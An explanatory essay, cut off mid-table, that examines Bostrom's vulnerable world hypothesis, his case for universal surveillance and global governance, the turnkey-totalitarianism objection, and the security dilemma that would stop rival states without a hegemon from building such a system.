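# The vulnerable world hypothesis and universal surveillance in a world without a hegemon

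## The hypothesis and the terms used in the debate

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing dangerous acts and at settling conflicts among themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and set it out in detail in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). One remedy he examines is universal surveillance, the continuous monitoring of everyone, everywhere, reliably enough for the authorities to intercept an attack before it happens. Such a system could fail if even one country stayed out, because an attacker could work there unobserved, and no government can currently compel all the others to join. The central question in the debate is therefore whether rival states could watch everyone well enough to prevent an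 attack if one inventive person were able to destroy a city or a continent.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball represents a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Others have been shades of grey, meaning moderately harmful or both good and bad. The results have been good on the whole, with the world's population growing roughly a thousandfold in ten thousand years and incomes and life expectancy rising over the last two centuries. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody seems to have drawn one, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. Inventions have ruined societies before, but they were other people's inventions, such as the ones that let Europeans cross the oceans and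 overwhelm the peoples of the Americas and Australia.

Balls come out of the urn and never go back in, which captures the important point that people cannot un-invent what they have invented. Bostrom concedes that the metaphor is otherwise crude. If the colour of each ball came as a complete surprise, nobody could steer research away from danger, so he suggests imagining that the balls also differ in texture, which gives some clue to their colour. He adds strings between the balls, since one discovery leads to others, and replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of competing ones. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, objected that the urn makes disaster look inevitable, because anyone who keeps drawing must eventually reach the black ball. Bostrom does not claim that disaster is inevitable. Whether the urn contains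 a black ball is an open question, and a society that draws one may still find a way to live with it.

Bostrom illustrates a black ball by changing one fact in the history of physics. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the hope of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to make. That difficulty, along with treaties and other nonproliferation efforts, has kept the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He calls this scenario "easy nukes" and asks what Szilard, or anyone else,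 could have done about it.

Szilard would first think of secrecy. He could ask the few physicists likely to have the same idea to stop publishing, but most would ignore him unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the knowledge he wants to contain. Even if they all kept quiet, that would only delay the discovery, because as physics advances, any inventive student could work it out.

Suppose next that he persuades the American government, as he and Einstein did in 1939, but that it responds by banning nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. The government must defend this extraordinary restriction in the courts and in Congress without explaining its purpose. Physics departments close, and the people forced out have both the training and the motive to work out the secret. Some of them succeed. One tells a colleague to impress him, and another publishes because he thinks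 the ban is wrong. Spies carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists discover it for themselves. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of letting the secret out, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. With 500 people and a one per cent chance for each, it exceeds 99 per cent.

The remaining option is to control the materials, but nobody can abolish metal and keep anything like a modern economy. A government could ban glass and batteries, but shards of glass would remain in the landscape for years and some people would hide their batteries. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would be destroying cities. To enforce the ban, the authorities would turn to informers, police raids on private homes, continuous digital monitoring and execution on the spot. Bostrom describes this as the optimistic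 scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses into nuclear civil wars that stop only when no one can still assemble a bomb. If civilization recovers, the danger will return because people will remember or rediscover how to make the weapon.

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, surveillance begins only after the first cities have been destroyed, as a way to enforce a ban on glass. His broader argument is that it should have been in place beforehand. Secrecy, research bans and control of materials all depend on some bottleneck, such as a small circle of experts or a rare ingredient, and "easy nukes" removes every bottleneck. The remaining option is to catch people while they are preparing an attack. The thought experiment gives no evidence that such a technology exists, but it shows how much the world's safety since 1945 has depended on the fact that weapons-grade uranium happens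 to be hard to produce.

### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's formal version of the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make civilizational devastation extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines both "civilizational devastation" and "semi-anarchic default condition".

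The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, and it has three features:

1. *Limited preventive policing.* Preventive policing means detecting and stopping a prohibited act before anyone carries it out. States today cannot make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
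2. *Limited global governance.* No reliable mechanism exists for solving the world's coordination problems, least of all where states believe that their vital security is at stake.
3. *Diverse motives.* Many people and governments pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few belong to what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual: those who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

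Bostrom calls the present world "semi-anarchic" partly because there is no authority above states, which is what scholars of international relations mean by "anarchy." He also means that states have limited control over what individuals do. Even well-run states that work hard to prevent murder still have murders. Societies can survive that failure rate at present, but they might not if the murderers had far more powerful tools.

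Civilizational devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. Either would be unprecedented. Fifteen per cent of humanity is now more than a billion people, and that share is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent at most, and output had largely recovered a few years later. Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at human extinction, but he chose a lower one because he wanted to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thinks that people who value privacy or national sovereignty would give up a good deal of either to prevent something well short of extinction.

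The hypothesis is conditional, so it can be true in a world that never suffers a catastrophe. Development might stop, although Bostrom thinks a general halt is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. The world might also leave the default condition in time, which he calls stabilizing a vulnerability. A vulnerability can close without this change if someone invents an affordable defence. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He repeats this position in *How Vulnerable Is the World?* (2021), an *Aeon* essay with Matthew van der Merwe.

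The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), accepts that Bostrom makes no claim about the actual world but questions a related claim, which he says many people in the technology business make, that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking. He writes that he has yet to see anyone produce a data series showing this trend. His objection has some force, because a long record of gradual change would be good evidence that the world is drifting towards "easy nukes". But the absence of such a record is weaker evidence against a single discovery that suddenly changes the situation, which is the case that worries Bostrom most.

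Readers also disagree about whether Bostrom advocates worldwide surveillance or only analyses it. In the exchange under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one side cites his statement that a general defence against certain black balls "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". That statement describes what a complete defence would require. He says that the hypothesis gives a reason to build such a system, but that there are weighty reasons against it and he is not offering a verdict on the balance.

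### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who would do the damage and why. "Easy nukes" is the model for a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. This residual is the people who would cause such destruction, whether out of hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. One person with a hydrogen bomb cannot end civilization, and building hundreds of bombs and smuggling them into hundreds of cities would still be very hard. But in a large enough population, hundreds of people acting independently would each destroy one city. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be over eight thousand people in a world of eight billion.

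A technology can reach the Type-1 threshold by being extremely easy to use or extremely destructive, and the more it has of one property, the less it needs of the other. Bostrom illustrates this with two cases in which five semi-skilled people work for a year to make a weapon. In "moderately easy nukes", they produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but the great majority of cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. In "moderately easy bio-doom", they produce a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. That world is clearly vulnerable, and Bostrom expects that civilization would fall within a few years. He notes that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda have already sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

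The expected death toll is the number of groups able to attack, times the share of them that try and succeed, times the deaths per attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each small bomb kills 50,000 people. It would take more than 20,000 bombs to pass the threshold of devastation by deaths alone, but only one release of a pathogen that kills two billion people. Surveillance would therefore have to be far more reliable against the pathogen. Stopping nine in ten bomb plots would save most of the cities, but stopping nine in ten pathogen releases would only delay the devastation, since a single release is enough to cause it.

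In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from a few powerful actors, usually states, that have both the ability to devastate civilization and an incentive to use it. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, largely because missile submarines were hard to find, and many strategists believe this kept the Cold War stable. In Bostrom's hypothetical, submarines are easy to track, one explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider radius, and nobody can detect a missile launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first would be relatively unharmed, or would at least expect to be. Each government would know this about the other, and fear alone could push them into war. Ordinary leaders would respond to these incentives, so a search for fanatics or other abnormal people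 would not detect the danger.

Incentives also drive Type-2b vulnerabilities, in which a great many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming" in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing raise temperatures by 15 or 20°C instead of the forecast of about 3°C. Secret cameras would add little here, because emissions build up slowly, governments can penalize polluters afterwards, and it does no great harm if a few escape.

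Type-0 covers cases of bad luck in which a technology carries a hidden risk and people mistakenly decide to go ahead with it, even though they mean well and cooperate perfectly. In Bostrom's example, "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment starts a reaction that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists who have studied this put its chance at practically nil, but experts sometimes miscalculate. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, with an upper limit of 8. The yield was 15 megatons because one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes, which they had assumed would play no part in the reaction, contributed to it.

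### Russell's question, and a world of rivals

Fears of this kind are as old as the atomic bomb. In a House of Lords debate on 28 November 1945, the physicist Lord Cherwell recalled trying to dispel a Type-0 worry, that a laboratory accident might set off all the earth's land and water (Hansard, 1945). Earlier that afternoon, the philosopher Bertrand Russell had asked more broadly whether it is "possible for a scientific society to continue to exist" or whether such a society must destroy itself. He was certain that atomic bombs would soon become much more destructive and much cheaper, and he outlined how one might ignite a far more violent explosion by fusing hydrogen, which was first done seven years later.

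The entry on the hypothesis at LessWrong, an online forum, lists this speech as arguably an early expression of it. Russell spoke only of nuclear war, and the entry cites the philosopher Toby Ord's explanation that nuclear power was then the only known technology that could cause a catastrophe on that scale. Russell was afraid of governments, a danger that is Type-2a in Bostrom's terms, and did not mention lone attackers. Viscount Maugham, who spoke next, said that no measures could protect the country against every future invention, and that statesmen could deal only with the dangers they knew about. Bostrom's proposal for a *general* capacity to survive black balls is an attempt at the kind of protection Maugham thought impossible.

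Russell's remedy was to abolish war. He argued that written prohibitions were useless, because a state that expects war loses more by obeying them than by breaking them. Abolishing war, he thought, required an international body that controlled atomic energy and was strong enough to defeat a great power, which the United Nations was not. He recognized that such a body would be hard to create. The Russians felt that everyone else would side against them in any dispute, so nobody could expect them to submit to a majority.

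Political theorists would now describe his difficulty as the lack of a hegemon, a state strong enough to impose rules on all the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a study of what very rapid progress in AI might bring, uses a more demanding definition, under which a hegemon is a country or coalition much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, and so in effect a world government. Bostrom allows that such a superpower would be enough for the purposes of the hypothesis if it could force a protective scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. A non-hegemonic world is one in which several powers can refuse or resist the rules that any one of them sets. In such a world, global governance has to come about by agreement, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also gives as the alternative to a hegemon, and universal surveillance needs the consent of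 every state able to keep inspectors out.

The security dilemma helps explain why consent is hard to get. John Herz coined the term in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022). Herz wrote in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) that groups living side by side with no authority above them fear attack, so they gather power to protect themselves. This makes their neighbours less secure, and the neighbours prepare for the worst in turn. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis noted that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, whereas a country that builds a navy to protect its shipping cannot avoid threatening every other country with a coast.

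How severe the dilemma is depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend using the technology of the day. Jervis reasons that a state can wait and see what its neighbours do, and trust them at less risk, when defence is easier, but hesitation may be fatal when attack is easier. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada announced that "there can be no adequate military defence" against atomic weapons (statement read to the Lords, Hansard, 15 November 1945), which describes a balance almost entirely in favour of attack. The "easy nukes" scenario extends this imbalance from governments to private individuals.

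Type-1 and Type-2a vulnerabilities thus call for different kinds of control. Controlling Type-1 vulnerabilities requires watching individuals, including those whom no punishment would deter. Bostrom's illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. The device is of little use against Type-2a vulnerabilities, which require restraining states, because a government that sees everything inside its own borders can still launch a first strike. Others would also have reason to seize the surveillance system. Gaining control of a defensive system and turning it against its purpose or the people it should protect is called subversion. Bostrom suggests structured transparency as a partial safeguard. It reveals only the information needed for an agreed purpose, and only to those entitled to it, for instance by requiring several independent parties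 to give permission before the system can operate.

Stronger surveillance and policing within states may worsen rivalry between them. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda efficiently. Surveillance could help by making it easier for each party to a treaty to check that the others are complying. But without a reliable way of settling international disputes, he thinks it equally plausible that stronger domestic surveillance and policing would on balance create or aggravate Type-2a vulnerabilities. He also allows that successful coordination between states might in theory make very effective national policing less likely. Rival governments cannot avoid the problem by forgoing surveillance, however. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that declines to watch its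 citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, leaves every other country exposed.

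## The case for universal surveillance with strong global governance

Bostrom arrives at universal surveillance by elimination. His hypothesis predicts devastation only if technological development continues and the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition, with its limited policing, limited global governance and diverse motives. He considers four responses, each of which might avert this by changing one of those conditions: restrict technology, change what people want, make preventive policing extremely effective, or establish effective global governance. He finds that restricting technology and changing motives would each help in particular cases but could not protect the world against black balls in general. That leaves policing and governance, and he thinks the world would need both against some weapons.

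### Why restraint and better motives fall short

Bostrom rules out a general halt to technology, partly because he defines technology to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines, so stopping it would mean ending almost all inventive activity. He prefers narrower restrictions. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes it easier for new countries to build a bomb, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He also favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Even a month's delay can matter if a technology carries a serious risk in every month before a defence arrives. But delay does not solve the problem of a weapon that remains much easier to build than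 any defence against it.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers (the "apocalyptic residual") would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the next weapon will be. If a new technology lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people, he thinks the true figure may be roughly as likely to be one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore just as uncertain, and could be one or thousands.

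He does not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the residual is one person in a million, or about 8,000 people, and the number of attackers needed is equally likely to fall in each of the roughly thirteen doublings between 1 and 8,000 (1 to 2, 2 to 4, and so on). Cutting the residual to 4,000 then saves civilization only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000, which has a one in thirteen chance, or about 8 per cent. More generally, if the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of *k* factors of ten, halving the residual removes log₁₀2 ÷ *k* of the risk, which is 10 per cent when *k* is three and 5 per cent when *k* is six. Even removing nine-tenths of the 8,000 would eliminate only about a quarter of the risk.

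The estimate depends on that even spread. Someone who thinks most new weapons would take thousands of successful attackers to devastate civilization, rather than a handful, should expect halving the number of attackers to help much more. But if a single attacker is enough, the residual has to fall to zero, and Bostrom cannot imagine achieving that without re-engineering human nature worldwide.

Changing people's motives is more likely to work when few people hold the dangerous capability. A new biological technique might at first require expertise found only in one kind of laboratory, and screening the staff more closely could then give defenders several years to prepare other defences. For Type-2a vulnerabilities, changing the attitudes of a few governments might be enough. Bostrom remarks that "safe first strike" would be much less alarming between states that regarded each other as Finland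 and Sweden do.

Bostrom is more pessimistic about Type-2b vulnerabilities, in which ordinary people do the damage for ordinary reasons. He imagines an act that saves each person some fraction of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. A saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2 per cent to tempt them, that would avert disaster only if the saving fell between 1 and 2 per cent.

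More familiar precautions have similar gaps. Secrecy and control of materials both fail in the "easy nukes" scenario. Deterrence fails against people who do not care about being caught, even if the police catch them all. If one laboratory proceeds cautiously, less cautious ones may follow it to the same discovery. Bostrom concludes that only stopping the attack itself offers anything like general protection against lone attackers.

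### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom says that how well the police could stop such acts depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from innocent behaviour. He thinks it plausible that a state that made full use of existing technology could already deal with a considerable part of the Type-1 range. As an example of very intensive surveillance, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after the prison design in which a guard can see every inmate.

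Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activity, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If the software detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a large office complex staffed around the clock, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

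Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of what else such a system could do. He also gives the system some protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers. In one variation, the system sends an anonymized feed to a hundred random citizens and forwards it to the authorities only if at least ten of them find it suspicious. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags. In the full version, encryption would not protect a plotter, because the authorities could see the screen and keyboard directly.

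The system can prevent an attack only if the preparations take longer than it takes the software to detect them, an officer to review the case and the police to arrive. The authorities have many chances to stop someone who needs a year to build a bomb, but someone who only has to connect a battery to a piece of metal may finish before the officer completes the review.

### What it would cost

Bostrom thinks such a system may soon be affordable because of falling prices for cameras, data transmission, storage and computing. He writes that if monitoring one person for a year cost around 140 US dollars, the whole world could be covered for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He offers this figure as an illustration and does not estimate the system's current cost.

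At 140 dollars a head, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP only if world GDP per head were above 14,000 dollars. In 2019, GDP per head was a little over 11,000 dollars at market exchange rates, so the system would have cost about 1.2 per cent of world GDP, more than claimed. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, GDP per head was roughly 17,000 to 18,000 dollars and the cost would have been about 0.8 per cent, so the claim was true on that measure.

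By the mid-2020s GDP per head had risen to about 14,000 dollars at market rates, too close to the threshold for rounded figures to show whether it had been passed. At purchasing-power parity it was well above the threshold. Part of the rise was inflation, which would also have raised the price of a system that cost 140 dollars in 2019. Countries buy chips and cameras on world markets, so market rates are the better guide to those costs, but purchasing-power parity is better for the wages of local police and monitoring staff.

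If the system prevented a billion deaths, the difference between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent would hardly matter, but whether anyone could run it for 140 dollars matters much more. That is about 1.6 cents per person per hour, and it would have to cover the tag, the transmission, storage and analysis of the recordings, and everyone who responds to an alarm. If each of eight billion people triggered one ten-minute review a year, the stations would need nearly 700,000 full-time officers. At one review a week, they would need about 35 million. The cost therefore depends heavily on how often the software flags innocent people.

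Countries also differ widely from this average. In a country with a GDP of 1,000 dollars a head, the system would take 14 per cent of national output. Richer countries would have to pay for monitoring in poorer ones or accept that it wouldn't happen.

Bostrom argues that at 140 dollars the system would plausibly save money even if it never prevented a catastrophe. It could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime, which would reduce spending on police, courts and prisons, and people might cooperate more readily if they trusted strangers more. He gives no figures for these savings, which he says depend on the system working as advertised.

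### Building it before the warning

Bostrom doubts that governments could safely wait for a black ball to appear before building the system, though waiting would avoid much of this expense and intrusion. A reliable worldwide system would take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support for it, and the warning might not last that long. For example, a leading laboratory might publish a paper, and a week later a blogger seeking readers might explain how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities might then have only days or hours to begin intensive monitoring.

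International agreement could be slower still, because governments have to explain why an arrangement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Bostrom adds that the world might need its defences before the danger was clear to everyone. Some people might deny the danger, and governments might be unable to explain it without teaching others how to make the weapon.

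Bostrom's main historical evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them. Giving up most of their weapons would have greatly reduced the risk and might have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but they achieved only limited disarmament after decades of effort. Bostrom acknowledges the Montreal Protocol, which successfully addressed ozone depletion, as a counterexample. Still, the nuclear precedent seems closer, because the protocol restricted a group of industrial chemicals, while an agreement on universal surveillance would affect every government's control over its own police and secrets.

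Public support for the system may come too late. Bostrom expects that after an "easy nukes" attack had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and would support the Panopticon just as readily. A pathogen that kills billions on its first release gives no such warning, and he accepts that the will to act might then never appear. The system would therefore have to exist beforehand in the cases where voters have least reason to demand it. He also suggests that societies could drift towards near-total monitoring, as people adopt new devices for convenience and new powers to fight particular crimes, until only a small further step is needed.

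Bostrom's compromise is to build the capacity in advance but leave most of it unused. A world able to begin extremely effective policing at short notice would already have left one part of the semi-anarchic default condition. Surveillance would intrude less on daily life, but this approach saves little work. If the authorities had to start within hours, people would already need to have the tags, and the network, software and trained officers would have to be ready. Somebody would also have to tell the software what to look for, which nobody may have known a week earlier if the weapon is new.

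### Turnkey totalitarianism

A surveillance system that is built but not yet switched on is also available to anyone who takes control of the government. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and presents the objection by quoting the writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined a law requiring cameras in every home. In his example, the police may activate a camera only with a warrant, and for many years they strictly obey the law. But the cameras are hard to remove, and sooner or later they may come under the control of people who would use them against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement.

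Bostrom accepts that building a universal surveillance system creates a risk of totalitarianism, even if its builders never intend to abuse it. He thinks structured transparency might make the system harder to misuse, but leaves open how likely that is to work. He argues that the project might still reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. If a calm, well-intentioned government builds the system early and carefully, it could pre-empt a worse version that a frightened or less scrupulous government might build during a crisis.

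Whether this is right depends on how likely the crisis is. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 25 per cent chance of a crisis that leads to a hurried project, and a 40 per cent chance that such a project would end in tyranny. Doing nothing then carries a 10 per cent risk of tyranny. The early project reduces that risk only if its own chance of ending in tyranny is below 10 per cent and it prevents the later project. If the crisis is less likely than this, the early project has to be safer.

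The second condition is especially hard to meet among rival states. A careful system in one democracy does not stop a dictatorship elsewhere from building a careless one, and might encourage it. Bostrom says in a note that even a system that worked perfectly and remained uncorrupted might inspire others without the same democratic safeguards. His argument is much stronger for a single country choosing between building now and building later than for the whole world.

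He also replies that the risk might be worth accepting even if the project did make totalitarianism more likely on balance. This is consistent with his view of what is at stake, but it requires comparing tyranny with devastation, which he does not attempt.

### Why surveillance needs global governance

Excellent policing in most countries would not be enough against a weapon that needs to work only once. Bostrom compares a state that refuses to monitor its citizens, however well governed otherwise, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and says other countries would have grounds for complaint. Biological research already has a milder version of this problem. The United States vets people who work with dangerous pathogens, but no one coordinates these checks worldwide, so a malicious researcher can look for a country with looser rules.

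Global governance would therefore have to bind unwilling governments, even when they believe their vital security is at stake. Bostrom limits this power to problems that could devastate civilization, such as great-power war, races to build weapons of mass destruction, and the control of possible black balls. The governing institution would not need to settle trade disputes or make states cooperate on other matters.

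In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe define effective global governance as a world order with a single decision-making entity. They suggest that this entity could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon or a highly robust system of cooperation between states, without choosing between them. In the 2019 paper, Bostrom also accepts a dominant superpower, and for the narrow purpose of surviving a black ball, he does not require it to act legitimately. A hegemon might also act faster than a conference of states, although he notes that if one country were that dominant, a weak form of global governance would presumably exist already.

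Without a hegemon, the other two arrangements both require rival governments to agree, and Bostrom's own account of how slowly they do so is a strong reason not to count on either.

A government that gained this much control over its own people could also become more dangerous. Bostrom worries that domestic surveillance may aggravate conflict between states, and he also describes a case in which rulers devastate civilization by killing their own populations. At present, mass murder on that scale would usually provoke revolt and ruin the economy. A centralized AI police force could remove the danger of revolt, and robots could replace the workers. He thinks the motive for killing would often weaken too, since a ruler who was safe from rebellion and had an automated economy would have the means to keep everyone comfortable. This is reassuring only if the ruler wants nothing but power and wealth,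 whereas the hypothesis assumes that some people want destruction for its own sake.

### A reason without a verdict

The vulnerable world hypothesis gives people a reason to favour surveillance and global governance, and Bostrom says that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Anyone who had not considered the hypothesis should become more favourable to surveillance, though they may still oppose it. Futurism reported Bostrom's appearance at a TED conference under the heading "Big Brother" and wrote, without this qualification, that he considers mass government surveillance necessary to prevent technology from destroying humanity.

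Philosophers call this a *pro tanto* reason, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. In the exchange under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the essay's author accepted that Bostrom argues this way and admitted to some loose wording on the point. Bostrom lists several dangers on the other side. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone cautious and conventional, and a harmful ideology that captured a world government might never permit an alternative. He says little about how serious these dangers are because they are already well known, and warns readers not to infer that he considers them weak.

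If the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, the world will have built the means of tyranny for little benefit beyond lower crime. Someone who puts the hypothesis at 5 per cent has a tenth as much reason to build a universal surveillance system as someone who puts it at 50 per cent, but faces much the same danger of abuse.

The elimination argument also sets a demanding standard. Bostrom puts aside restraint and better motives because each gives only partial protection. He describes surveillance that works everywhere and almost never fails, and says that, combined with effective global governance, it would be enough to stabilize most vulnerabilities. A real system would miss some plotters and some countries, which would make it another partial measure. Governments would then have to compare it with cheaper measures by how much danger each removes. Bostrom's practical advice is close to this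 approach. He suggests that anyone trying to protect civilization might begin with limited steps such as closer oversight of biotechnology, but adds that general protection may require fundamental changes in policing or governance.

### His later statements

The 2021 *Aeon* essay keeps the main argument and again gives no judgment on the overall balance. Bostrom and van der Merwe repeat the warning about turnkey totalitarianism but leave out the $140 figure and the suggestion that an early project might pre-empt a worse one. Since the essay is a short version for general readers, the omissions are weak evidence that Bostrom had changed his mind.

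Bostrom later told UnHerd that an existential risk need not involve extinction. Humanity could also become permanently trapped in a very bad state, and he gave the example of a global totalitarian surveillance dystopia that nobody could overthrow. This affects the trade-off in the 2019 paper, because civilization might recover from a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity but by definition could not recover from such a tyranny. A surveillance system that prevented the disaster but made the tyranny slightly more likely may therefore not be worth building.

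By 2026 Bostrom was writing mainly about AI. Asked in Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026) whether humanity already lives in a vulnerable world, he replied that AI and biotechnology were "at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilization. He found it harder to tell with information systems such as social media, whose damage might take a long time to become visible. He listed the use of AI to run totalitarian regimes and to create weapons of mass destruction among the dangers to manage. He also guessed that more cooperation between the major powers would be better, but what he suggested was far more modest than an authority able to overrule the American and Chinese governments. Chinese investors might buy shares in American AI companies, and American investors in Chinese ones, so that each side would gain from the other's success.

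Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when developing AI much more capable than humans would be best for people now alive. He argues that even a considerable risk of catastrophe may be worth taking, partly because such AI could cure diseases and counter new bioweapons. In 2019 he looked to policing and governance for general protection, and he now gives more attention to what advanced technology might do. He discusses a possible pause in AI development but does not revisit the Panopticon, so the paper is not direct evidence that he has withdrawn the earlier argument.

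A pause in AI development raises the same dilemma. Bostrom warns that governments might enforce it with a strong control apparatus that pushes the future in a totalitarian direction. Without tight worldwide enforcement, development could continue in secret programmes or in the states least willing to cooperate. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to slow down on its own, because this requires no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. If American and Chinese projects were level, he suggests that the two countries might suspend large training runs for a limited period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest AI centres were idle.

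## The case that rival states could not build it: the security dilemma

Universal surveillance would require much more of the American and Chinese governments than inspections of a few idle AI centres. Each would have to let outsiders check what went on in its laboratories, barracks and private homes. Even if such a system would protect everybody, rival governments might refuse to build it, because each might want the protection but fear what the others would do with the access.

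### From Herz to Jervis

When John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950, the United States and the Soviet Union both had the atomic bomb. His *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* treats their rivalry as the extreme form of a problem that human societies have faced throughout history. Fear is enough to produce the dilemma, even between groups that do not want to conquer anyone.

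The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at the same time. He argued in a 1951 book that state leaders and diplomats had no prospect of overcoming their mutual suspicion, according to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article about Herz and the nuclear age. If he was right, rival governments would not open their territory to one another however much they feared lone attackers.

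Jervis was more hopeful. If the dilemma is so severe, he asked, why "are we not all dead?" He looked for the conditions that make it milder, beginning with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather share the stag than have anything else, but if one man runs off after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others get nothing. Each hunter will therefore stay only if he expects the rest to stay. He may worry that another man does not understand the plan, cannot resist a rabbit, or distrusts somebody else in the group. If he says so, he makes the others more likely to leave.

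Governments also cannot bind their successors. A government that opened its territory to a friendly neighbour would have to consider who might rule that neighbour in twenty years, because the new rulers would inherit the maps and recordings.

Officials can also overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, or if both did. He favoured building, since Britain would be much worse off if only Russia had a railway. He never mentioned that neither might build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. A ministry that asks only whether its own surveillance is better than its rival's would make the same mistake.

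### Four possible worlds

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on the offence-defence balance and on whether states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. If a government can buy protection that is useless for attack, its neighbours have no reason to be alarmed, and it can show that it is peaceful by buying only that kind. Combining these two conditions gives four possible worlds.

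| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive measures look like offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and may gain by striking first | The security dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often be secure at the same time |
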